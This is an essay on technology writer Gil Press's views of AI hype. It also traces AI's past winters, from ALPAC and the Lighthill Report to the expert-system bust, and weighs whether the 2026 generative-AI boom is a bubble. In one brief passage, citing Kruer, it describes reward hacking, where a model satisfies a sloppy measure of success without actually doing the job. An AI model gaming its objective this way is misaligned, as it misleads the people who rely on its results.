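# Gil Press on AI winters and the current AI boom

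## Gil Press and his use of AI history

Gil Press is a technology writer and Forbes contributor who comments on new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), through its history. AI has been through several booms and downturns. The current boom rests on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content, and many people ask whether it will end as earlier ones did. In two columns from February 2018, Press is openly sceptical of AI publicity, but he does not forecast a downturn in either. The title of a Forbes column he wrote in 2025 is a question that includes the word "bubble", but his answer is not established here.

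### Winters, hype cycles and bubbles

An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it both fall sharply. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, include slower progress in the definition and attribute winters to unmet expectations or technical limits. They call each enthusiastic phase between winters an "AI summer". Most accounts date the first winter to the 1970s, when James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. They place another after the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' if-then rules to a narrow problem. Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research* that such busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

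The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that list. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the real winter came only in the late 1980s. The years around 2000 pose a similar problem. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 illustrations of AI's history and rescaled each one to a "temperature", with +10 at its highest point and −10 at its lowest. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet in those years there was a boom in research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines so that software could act on them for people. Since every illustration gets a −10 somewhere, however mild its worst years were, the chart measures how people picture the period, not how much money the field lost.

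Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind of generative AI. Much of their progress came from the transformer, a 2017 neural-network design that made training more efficient and helped models handle context better.

The hype cycle is a model of a technology's path from inflated expectations through disappointment to productive use. The research firm Gartner introduced it in 1995, and it combines two curves. A bell-shaped curve of expectations rises as excitement spreads from person to person, then falls when people run into the technology's limits. An S-shaped curve of the technology's maturity rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The combined curve has an early peak, a dip and a gentler climb. Gartner calls the stages the Innovation Trigger, the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the Trough of Disillusionment, the Slope of Enlightenment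 and the Plateau of Productivity.

A trough is narrower in scope than an AI winter, because a hype cycle follows one technology while a winter covers the whole field. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI's history as many overlapping hype cycles, with neural networks and software agents each going through more than one. So enthusiasm for generative AI could sink while money moved to another branch of AI. Gartner described something similar in *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024). It placed generative AI past the peak and expected more of that year's value to come from projects using other AI techniques, alone or in combination with generative AI. The hype cycle model also has no timetable, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found that existing research gives firms and investors little guidance on when to get in, expand or get out.

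In an investment bubble, spending and prices rest on expected earnings that may not arrive. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, gives a stricter economic definition, in which asset prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. Investors can create a bubble by overestimating growth, as in the dot-com boom, or by deciding that underlying value no longer matters, as in the Dutch tulip mania. A bubble can burst without the technology failing, as when the web survived the dot-com crash, and a government can cut research grants even when no shares are involved.

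### From market research to technology history

Press worked as a research and marketing executive at NORC, a social research institute in Chicago; Digital Equipment Corporation, a minicomputer maker; and EMC, a data-storage company. He then became managing partner of gPress, a market research and publishing consultancy. Foreign Policy's contributor note describes the earlier posts as senior management positions and lists two blogs on big data. Press goes further on his history blog, writing that he "launched the Big Data conversation".

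Many of his histories are chronologies. For "A Very Short History of Data Science" he collected milestones in the use of the term and successive attempts to define it, and asked readers to send more. His blog has long marked anniversaries, such as those of AT&T's 1924 demonstration of pictures sent by telephone wire and the 1865 signing of the first International Telegraph Convention. He sometimes writes about events he witnessed himself. He recalls standing in a packed Symphony Hall in Boston in October 1988 to see Steve Jobs's NeXT computer play a duet with a violinist. The machine had an optical drive and no hard disk, because Jobs had decided that the computer of the future would not need one.

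Press has spent decades around the selling of computers, which probably explains what he looks for. His 2018 AI columns rely on what people said about machines at the time. They hardly use research budgets or company accounts, which one would need to date an AI winter or diagnose a bubble.

### Two columns from February 2018

Press published *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* on 10 February 2018, the anniversary of the first game that a computer won against a reigning world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in that 1996 game but lost the match 4–2. An upgraded version won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Press attributes Deep Blue's success to its ability to examine 200 million moves a second, which he calls brute force.

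Press focuses on how journalists reacted, and he discusses two who took a machine's surprising move as a sign of a mind. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, writing in the Weekly Standard in 1997, had attributed the 1996 win to fast calculation, but he thought the machine played like a human in one move of the rematch's second game, and this frightened him. Press compares his reaction with a March 2016 Wired article by Cade Metz, written after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Metz also singled out one move, the 37th of one game, as the moment when the machine went beyond calculation and showed something like understanding.

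Press answers Metz by pointing out that AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and he describes deep learning, the neural-network method it used, as brute-force statistics. He also thinks the people who build these systems have changed for the worse. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, had flatly denied that it was an AI project. Google's programmers, Press writes, did nothing to discourage talk of human-like machines and often promoted it. Peter Norvig is the one exception he knows of. Press ends the column by recommending a Wired article by Tom Simonite on exaggerated claims that AI had beaten people at reading, and by advising readers to "beware of fake AI news and be less afraid."

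The comparison holds up well as a point about journalism but less well as one about technology. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of chess moves using an evaluation that its makers had largely designed by hand. AlphaGo's networks learned from games which moves were worth examining, and that learning made Go tractable. Calling both "brute force" hides this difference. Press also suggests that the celebrated moves may have been software bugs but doesn't develop the idea.

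Part of his objection is also philosophical. He complains that observers think humans and machines differ only in complexity, and he links this belief to a materialism he clearly does not share. Someone with his view will doubt talk of machine minds however good the machines become. But that view has little bearing on whether AI products will earn money, since a program can be useful to a business without understanding anything.

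The second column, *Debating the Impact of AI on Jobs* (2018), appeared on 25 February and covers two centuries of argument about machines and work. It opens with Lord Byron's speech to the House of Lords on 27 February 1812, against a bill to make breaking lace-making machines punishable by death. Press then turns to Byron's daughter, Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. He takes from her the view that such machines extend human intelligence rather than replace it.

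Press also takes from Lovelace the observation that people tend first to overrate a new subject and then, on finding that they went too far, to undervalue it. He sees this as an early form of Amara's Law, the Silicon Valley maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Both treat the later disappointment as just as mistaken as the early enthusiasm. But Lovelace describes only a swing of opinion, while Amara's Law adds that the technology's eventual effect will be bigger than people expect. Press does not connect the passage to research funding or to any coming slump, though a reader could see an AI winter in Lovelace's second phase, when people undervalue the subject.

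Press's later examples are also mixed. In 1956 the sociologist Daniel Bell thought predictions of factories without workers "silly", yet he expected many older workers to struggle to find suitable jobs again, and some small areas to become depressed as industries left. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1965 that machines were gradually making human labour redundant. Press ends with another economist, Hal Varian, who argued in 2018 that only demography allows predictions a decade or two ahead, and that automation was arriving just in time for a shortage of workers. Press doesn't say whether he agrees, but Varian's view would be a strange ending for a column meant to warn that AI was about to stall.

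### Does Press predict another downturn?

Press does not predict another AI winter in either 2018 column, and no such prediction appears in the works that cite his later writing. His scepticism does not imply one, because someone can believe that people oversold AI in the past and are overselling it now, yet reject the claims that share prices are too high and that funding will collapse.

Press's account of Deep Blue's reception clearly makes the point that people saw far more in the machine than its own programmers did. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) later cited "Press, 2020" in its account of AI's development, saying that expert systems were "the new new thing" in the 1980s and that roughly two thirds of Fortune 500 companies used them daily. Taken alone, that figure shows how popular the systems were. It becomes a cautionary tale only with the bust that followed, and ARF does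 not report whether Press drew that lesson.

Press also makes the second claim, but he was writing in February 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. He was judging the publicity around systems that played board games and took reading tests. Extending that judgment to generative AI would require a new argument.

Neither column mentions share prices. The only lead on them is Press's 2025 Forbes column, "Are we at peak AI bubble and the cusp of AI moment?" Wilson cites it in *NLP Meets the World*, which advises researchers in natural language processing (computing with human language) on how to talk to journalists. The citation supports only the statement that people widely acknowledge the possibility of an AI bubble. Wilson defines an AI bubble as an unsustainable level of public interest that exceeds what AI can do, so there could be a bubble even if every share were fairly priced. The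 other article Wilson cites for the same statement has a title about a bubble in computer science, which suggests that the citation of Press's column was not meant to show what kind of bubble he had in mind.

Press's own work also includes a loose use of the word "bubble". In May 2011 he interviewed Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, who thought there was an "innovation bubble" because the word "innovation" was on everybody's lips. This was Metcalfe's opinion, not Press's, and it was about talk rather than asset prices. In the 2025 title, "peak" implies a fall to come, while "the cusp of AI moment" sounds like something about to begin. The title would fit a column arguing that prices will drop and the technology will flourish anyway, but it would fit several other arguments equally well.

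As for the collapse of funding, Wilson warns that the end of a bubble would bring an unpredictably sharp decline in resources, but presents this as a consequence of the metaphor and does not attribute it to Press. Neither Wilson nor ARF reports that Press gave a date for a new winter or a condition under which he would expect one. He may have done so in the 2025 column, or in his Forbes column of 29 March 2024 on the history of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). It is not established what he argues in either column, so they cannot count as evidence of whether he expects a winter.

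## The downturns of the 1970s and 1980s

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big funding cut came in machine translation, several years before the usual dates for the first AI winter. American agencies had funded this research since the 1950s, largely because they wanted to read Soviet science. Researchers hoped to translate Russian technical text into English indistinguishable from an American scientist's own writing. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency eventually wanted to know what their money was producing, so they asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964.

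ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none soon would. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version cost more than ordinary translation and took slightly longer. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower, than people reading a human translation. The report also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better than the machine output of 1964. The demonstration had used simple, selected text, and it had raised hopes that later translations of real articles did not meet.

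ALPAC's economic argument was at least as damaging. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's machine system, with human editing, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Even a much better program would have had to compete with cheap translators who had time to spare.

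The committee wanted some research on language and computers to continue. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, and its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. But Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. He also corrects parts of the popular account. ALPAC put government spending at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million is closer, because ALPAC's total included equipment and work only loosely related to translation. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, before ALPAC reported, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

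### Lighthill's attack and the replies

Elsewhere in AI, expectations were still high. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 but warns that later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, though in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field better shows the range of opinion. About 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty.

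In Britain the Science Research Council paid for much of the work, and grant applications were piling up. The Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents his survey and four responses.

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to build and test theories of the brain and nervous system. He thought both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. Category B was meant to connect them. He labelled it "Building Robots", but he also put chess programs, problem solving and conversation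 about toy blocks there. He thought it had failed and that without it there was no single field called AI, only separate kinds of work that belonged with engineering or with biology.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has *n* options at each step and needs *r* steps to reach its goal faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible paths. With ten options, six steps give a million paths and twelve give a trillion, so faster computers only help a little. Programmers got round this with heuristics, rules of thumb for where to look. Lighthill argued that these came from human experience of one narrow problem. The best chess programs of the day played like good amateurs at an English county club, and he mostly credited the people who had written the programs' formulas for judging a position.

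The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended category B, saying that the letter should stand for "basic" research. He said this work sought general principles of intelligent behaviour and had already given the other two categories their programming languages and many of their ideas. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that nobody could yet say how far heuristics could overcome it. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, whose country supported at least twenty times as much research. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which are tools for testing aerodynamics rather than the science itself.

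The other two respondents were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him and thought "artificial intelligence" was a harmful label for a mix of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins accepted the criticism of AI as technology but valued it as a way to make theories of the mind precise enough to test. Even Sutherland thought there was little first-class basic AI research in Britain and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, on it.

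Lighthill's strongest evidence concerned programs that worked. He singled out DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from laboratory data, and credited its success to the detailed knowledge of chemistry its makers had built into it. Builders of expert systems took the same approach in the next boom.

The Council may not have wanted a neutral opinion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that the Council steered Lighthill from the start, and that he believed throughout his career in research tied closely to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. The survey damaged British AI research. An introductory note to the archived *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites, the government ended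 support in all but two universities. Large-scale funding returned only with the Alvey programme, after a review meeting in September 1982.

### DARPA and the missing first winter

In the United States the main funder was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Some histories say that its AI funding fell around 1973. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which pushed the agency away from basic research and towards work with a military purpose. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 panel, includes an exchange about cuts to speech research. A questioner recalled that DARPA had paid several centres to work on continuous speech from 1970 to 1975, that people saw the project as a failure, and that severe cuts followed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who had not been there at the time, said that from what colleagues had told him, the agency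 had sacrificed speech research to newer interests but kept most of the AI programme intact.

That and other evidence from the period count against a general freeze. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepts that Lighthill and the Mansfield Amendment hurt basic research, but says the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis remembered the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) growing explosively in 1974, the year after the winter supposedly began.

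Haigh makes the full case in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of his research, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost some easy government money, and people at those few laboratories later described their own trouble as the whole field's. Meanwhile, membership and conference attendance grew, and AI research spread to more countries. Growing membership doesn't prove that there was more money per researcher. But if a winter means a sharp fall in both interest and funding across the field, the 1970s do not qualify, although Britain and American machine translation each had a winter of their own.

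### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

An expert system keeps its if-then rules in one store, and a separate program applies them to the facts of a case. When the facts match the "if" part of a rule, the program carries out the "then" part, which often creates a new fact that sets off another rule. Here is a simplified, made-up chain for checking a computer order:

- If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, then add a controller.
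- If a controller has no slot in the cabinet and no slot is free, then add a second cabinet.
- If the order has two cabinets, then add a cable to connect them.

A customer who orders one disk drive may therefore end up with a controller, a cabinet and a cable. The program can also list the rules it used, so an engineer can check its reasoning.

Digital Equipment Corporation, where Press once worked, used a system called R1, later XCON, for this kind of job. Digital's computers came in many combinations of parts, and a missing part meant a delayed or faulty delivery. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

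Those figures suggest that R1 was a poor guide to what other buyers could expect. DuPont's systems saved about $100,000 each on average, a tiny fraction of R1's savings, though that may well have been worthwhile for a cheap program. The industry still grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes.

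Few people in this boom were promising human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about narrow, commercially useful systems. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolated from computer power rather than from expert systems. He admits that the collection may be heavily biased, but magazine articles of the time also support his conclusion. A 1984 article in Fortune criticised inflated claims for expert systems, and most of the claims concerned specialised work such as medical diagnosis.

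The system's weakness was its rules. Suppose Digital starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule above still applies, so the program adds an unneeded controller, and perhaps a cabinet to hold it. A human engineer would notice the mistake at once, but the program has no wider knowledge of computers, which is why people called such systems brittle. Someone has to write an exception, check every other rule that depends on controllers, and repeat the work when the next product arrives. With thousands of rules, this upkeep becomes a permanent expense.

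Getting knowledge out of experts was also hard. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that some people could build very interesting systems with the same tools others had failed with, because the difficult part was analysing what an expert knows. He expected AI to get the blame for the failures. He also mocked the belief that 30,000 rules would succeed where fewer had failed.

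### What the 1984 panel said

McDermott and colleagues' transcript from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) supports only part of the common story that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned the meeting that a winter was coming. Schank, of Yale University, spoke, but Minsky is not among the listed speakers. His name comes up only when the journalist Mitch Waldrop mentions a different event that they had both attended. Minsky and Schank did appear together as critics of expert systems in the 1984 Fortune article, which may be how the story started.

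The chair, Drew McDermott, described the "AI Winter", a phrase he said some people were already using. In his worst case, DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme would collapse within five years, Japan's project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the backlash. He did not think this or even a milder version was likely, but he raised it because he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

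Schank thought the press was irrelevant and big business was the danger. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and research money would disappear. He was just as worried that talented people were leaving science to build products.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had created R1, doubted that false expectations would drive customers away. He went through four kinds, such as believing that every project will succeed or that a successful system never makes mistakes, and argued that in each case disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and keep using it. This is a good argument about customers who have a useful program, but it works less well for those who paid for one that never became useful, and he underestimated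 how many of them there were. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but could not say how much money they saved.

Ohlander correctly expected a shake-out among computer makers and expert-system companies, but he thought government funding would continue and probably grow. He put the chances of another cut like the one in speech research at "nil".

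### The bust and what survived it

The market for Lisp machines, computers built to run the main AI programming language, was the first to collapse. Companies such as Symbolics sold them at high prices to people developing expert systems, but by 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Disappointment with AI contributed to the collapse, but cheaper general-purpose computers would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if every expert system had worked.

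Government funding then fell too. In 1983 DARPA had launched Strategic Computing, a programme whose plans included a self-driving vehicle. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, had a low opinion of expert systems and cut AI funding sharply. The programme soon stopped most new spending on AI. McDermott's worst case, which he had thought unlikely, came partly true within about the five years he had given it.

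Haigh accepts this winter, and in Communications of the ACM he describes the 1980s boom as a government-funded bubble and the two decades after it as a slump. His best evidence, reported in the same publication's *Between the Booms*, is attendance at AI conferences. It fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Start-ups lost their investors, and grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. Yet Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

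Some of the technology survived under other names. Companies went on automating decisions with if-then rules in the 1990s, but they called it business logic. The renaming had started before the bust. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said his group was already trying to replace the term "AI" with "knowledge systems". This makes the size of the winter hard to measure, because a count of projects labelled AI leaves out work that continued under a new label. Galanos (2023) would abandon the opposition between winters and summers altogether, because AI and internet applications developed together.

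Other researchers made progress with methods that had little to do with expert systems. In 1988, Judea Pearl published his work on Bayesian networks, which update degrees of belief as evidence comes in. A speech group at IBM, whose work the company had not regarded as AI, had replaced hand-written language rules with statistics drawn from huge amounts of text, and by the early 1990s this approach was mainstream in language research. Neural networks, which AI textbooks had dropped by the 1980s, revived largely outside the leading AI laboratories. Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines, about three years before AI conference attendance reached its lowest point.

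## Whether the current boom repeats the pattern

### The case that it does

Some expert systems, such as R1, made a lot of money, but the industry still collapsed because buyers had paid for far more than the technology could do outside a few well-chosen jobs. People who expect generative AI to go the same way may still find it useful but think investors are paying for something much better than what exists. Press's two columns from 2018 can't settle whether the pattern is repeating, since both predate the boom.

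Senator finds several of the same features in both booms. In the 1980s, people wrote experts' knowledge into programs by hand. Language models learn from unchecked internet text and store what they learn as numerical weights that people can hardly inspect. Both techniques needed special hardware and attracted a rush of researchers. At the AAAI's annual conference, the number of papers with large language models in their titles rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

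His history of the companies is more worrying than these counts. Firms such as Teknowledge sold "shells", expert systems with the rules left out, and customers had to supply their own. That business failed because finding and writing the rules was most of the cost. Even a finished system often dealt with only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for example, did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. A company that buys a general-purpose chatbot today also has to fit it to its own records and staff. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

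Kruer (2026) gives a newer version of this argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. He thinks AI companies can now train a model to do almost any task that has an exact measure of success. But someone has to write that measure, and if it is sloppy, the model may satisfy it without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. Few people know both a subject and how to specify it rigorously. By his anecdotal estimate, a typical processor project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the chip as designing it. If he is right, the expense that made expert systems fail now lies in writing tests instead of rules.

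AI predictions also have a poor record of coming true on time. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), collected 239 public predictions and promises with target years, the earliest from 1958. Thirteen came true on time, five late and 17 in part, while 89 still have not come true. But Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 concern self-driving cars, so one man and one industry strongly affect the result.

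### The case that it does not

R1 could only configure Digital's computers. A single language model can write code, translate a contract and explain a tax form, and nobody has to rewrite its rules when a new product comes out. If it is told in its instructions that a disk drive has a built-in controller, it will normally leave out a separate one.

Investment is also much larger now. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, more than 80 times as much after inflation, and 78 percent of organisations were using AI for at least one function. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and work alongside ordinary computing equipment. A repeat of the Lisp machines' collapse therefore looks less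 likely, although large companies can still overspend.

Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, argued that earlier winters came mainly because AI had failed to produce impressive results. Otherwise, he thought, companies would have invested even after academic funding dried up. He answered complaints about unreliability by arguing that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, where it often fails, and stop noticing tasks once it does them dependably. In an earlier test, GPT-3 had correctly sorted at most two of 50 lists of ten single-digit numbers, while ChatGPT sorted all five that Grunewald gave it. Five lists is a tiny sample, but later models have made similar gains on much harder tasks.

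Senator sees three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of expectations, funding dries up and researchers stop calling their work AI, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet eventually did. He expects, and hopes for, realism, with language models becoming one component among many, much as if-then rules became a feature of database software. The hype cycle is little help in choosing between these endings, since Senator placed generative AI just before the peak of inflated expectations, while Gartner had placed it past the peak in 2024. He was writing in 2025, when the release of GPT-5 had just made people more doubtful about ever-larger models, and much has happened since.

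### Whether the technology is failing its promises

In 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people considered the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine translation demonstration of 1954 looked good because it used simple, selected sentences, but that explanation doesn't apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

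Kruer would reply that pure mathematics is the field best suited to AI. A theorem's statement is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and a proof checker called Lean can reject a wrong proof automatically. A manager who wants a good report has no such checker. So these results show that the technology has not stalled, but not how well it will do in an ordinary office.

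Other evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers measure its errors as "loss", or log-perplexity:

*L* = −(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of pieces in a text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity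 fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then two years of research improvements arrived at once. If so, the steep stretch partly makes up for the flat one before it and shouldn't be extrapolated far into the future. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since acknowledged that two indexes of AI capability show no such break, and has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

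Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at capabilities directly and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can reasonably disagree about whether progress sped up again in 2026 or continued at a fast pace, but neither would resemble the late 1980s.

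Sceptics have better evidence on open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks where success is easy to verify. When AI agents did open-ended research and wrote it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a similar test, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

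Benchmarks may also overstate AI's ability at the jobs it does well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Anyone who values a company by the benchmark curve would be making a huge error. But these gaps measure how far AI falls short of a forecast, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon was still growing between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

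A model can be poor at open-ended work and still be valuable to people who do it. METR estimated that by October the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled, probably in large part because of AI. Kahn adds that the true figure could be anything from a 30 percent speed-up to a tripling, and that Anthropic restricted what METR could examine and publish. A model that sped up research by even 30 percent would be a useful product.

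Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The promise most in doubt is that AI will very soon replace most office workers outright. Kruer thinks investors have priced AI companies on the assumption that it will. If so, they could lose a great deal even while the technology keeps improving.

### Whether revenue can support the spending

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier. No expert-system company grew nearly that fast. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company had a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes. Its operating loss was $567 million, only about 3 percent of revenue.

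Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry than its losses. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The bills will not all come due at once, but the company needs to grow a lot before they do.

In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, an article in the newsletter Exponential View, Warren and Gildea (2026) ask the same question of the whole industry. Gildea identified about 200 booms that needed a large physical build-out, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Like those booms, AI relies on outside money, much of it borrowed, and has companies that let investors bet on AI alone. Unlike them,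 it already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

That margin will not last without rapid growth. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold over the two years. If "cover" means breaking even, this implies that the yearly cost will nearly quadruple. Companies can still avoid some of that cost by cancelling chip orders that suppliers have not delivered.

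Growth of 64 percent a year is about 4.2 percent a month. Anthropic is a useful comparison, though it is only one company. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued in October that the company's revenue had barely grown between July and September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* ("Anthropic's results are 'good but not good enough'"), reports an estimate of 3.4 to 6.6 percent a month for August and September, down from about 33 percent a month earlier in the year. The required 4.2 percent falls within that range.

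The estimate is sensitive to small revisions, however. It takes $65 billion as Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, subtracts a twelfth of that from the quarter's total, which was reported at the time as $16.8 billion, and works out what growth would produce the remainder. Using the later figure of $17 billion raises the lower estimate from 3.4 to about 4.5 percent, which moves it from below the required rate to above it. Two months of data can't show whether demand has flattened. Falling prices are a more lasting concern, because a company may earn no more from its customers even if they use more AI each month.

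Debt could turn disappointing growth into a wider problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and around 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

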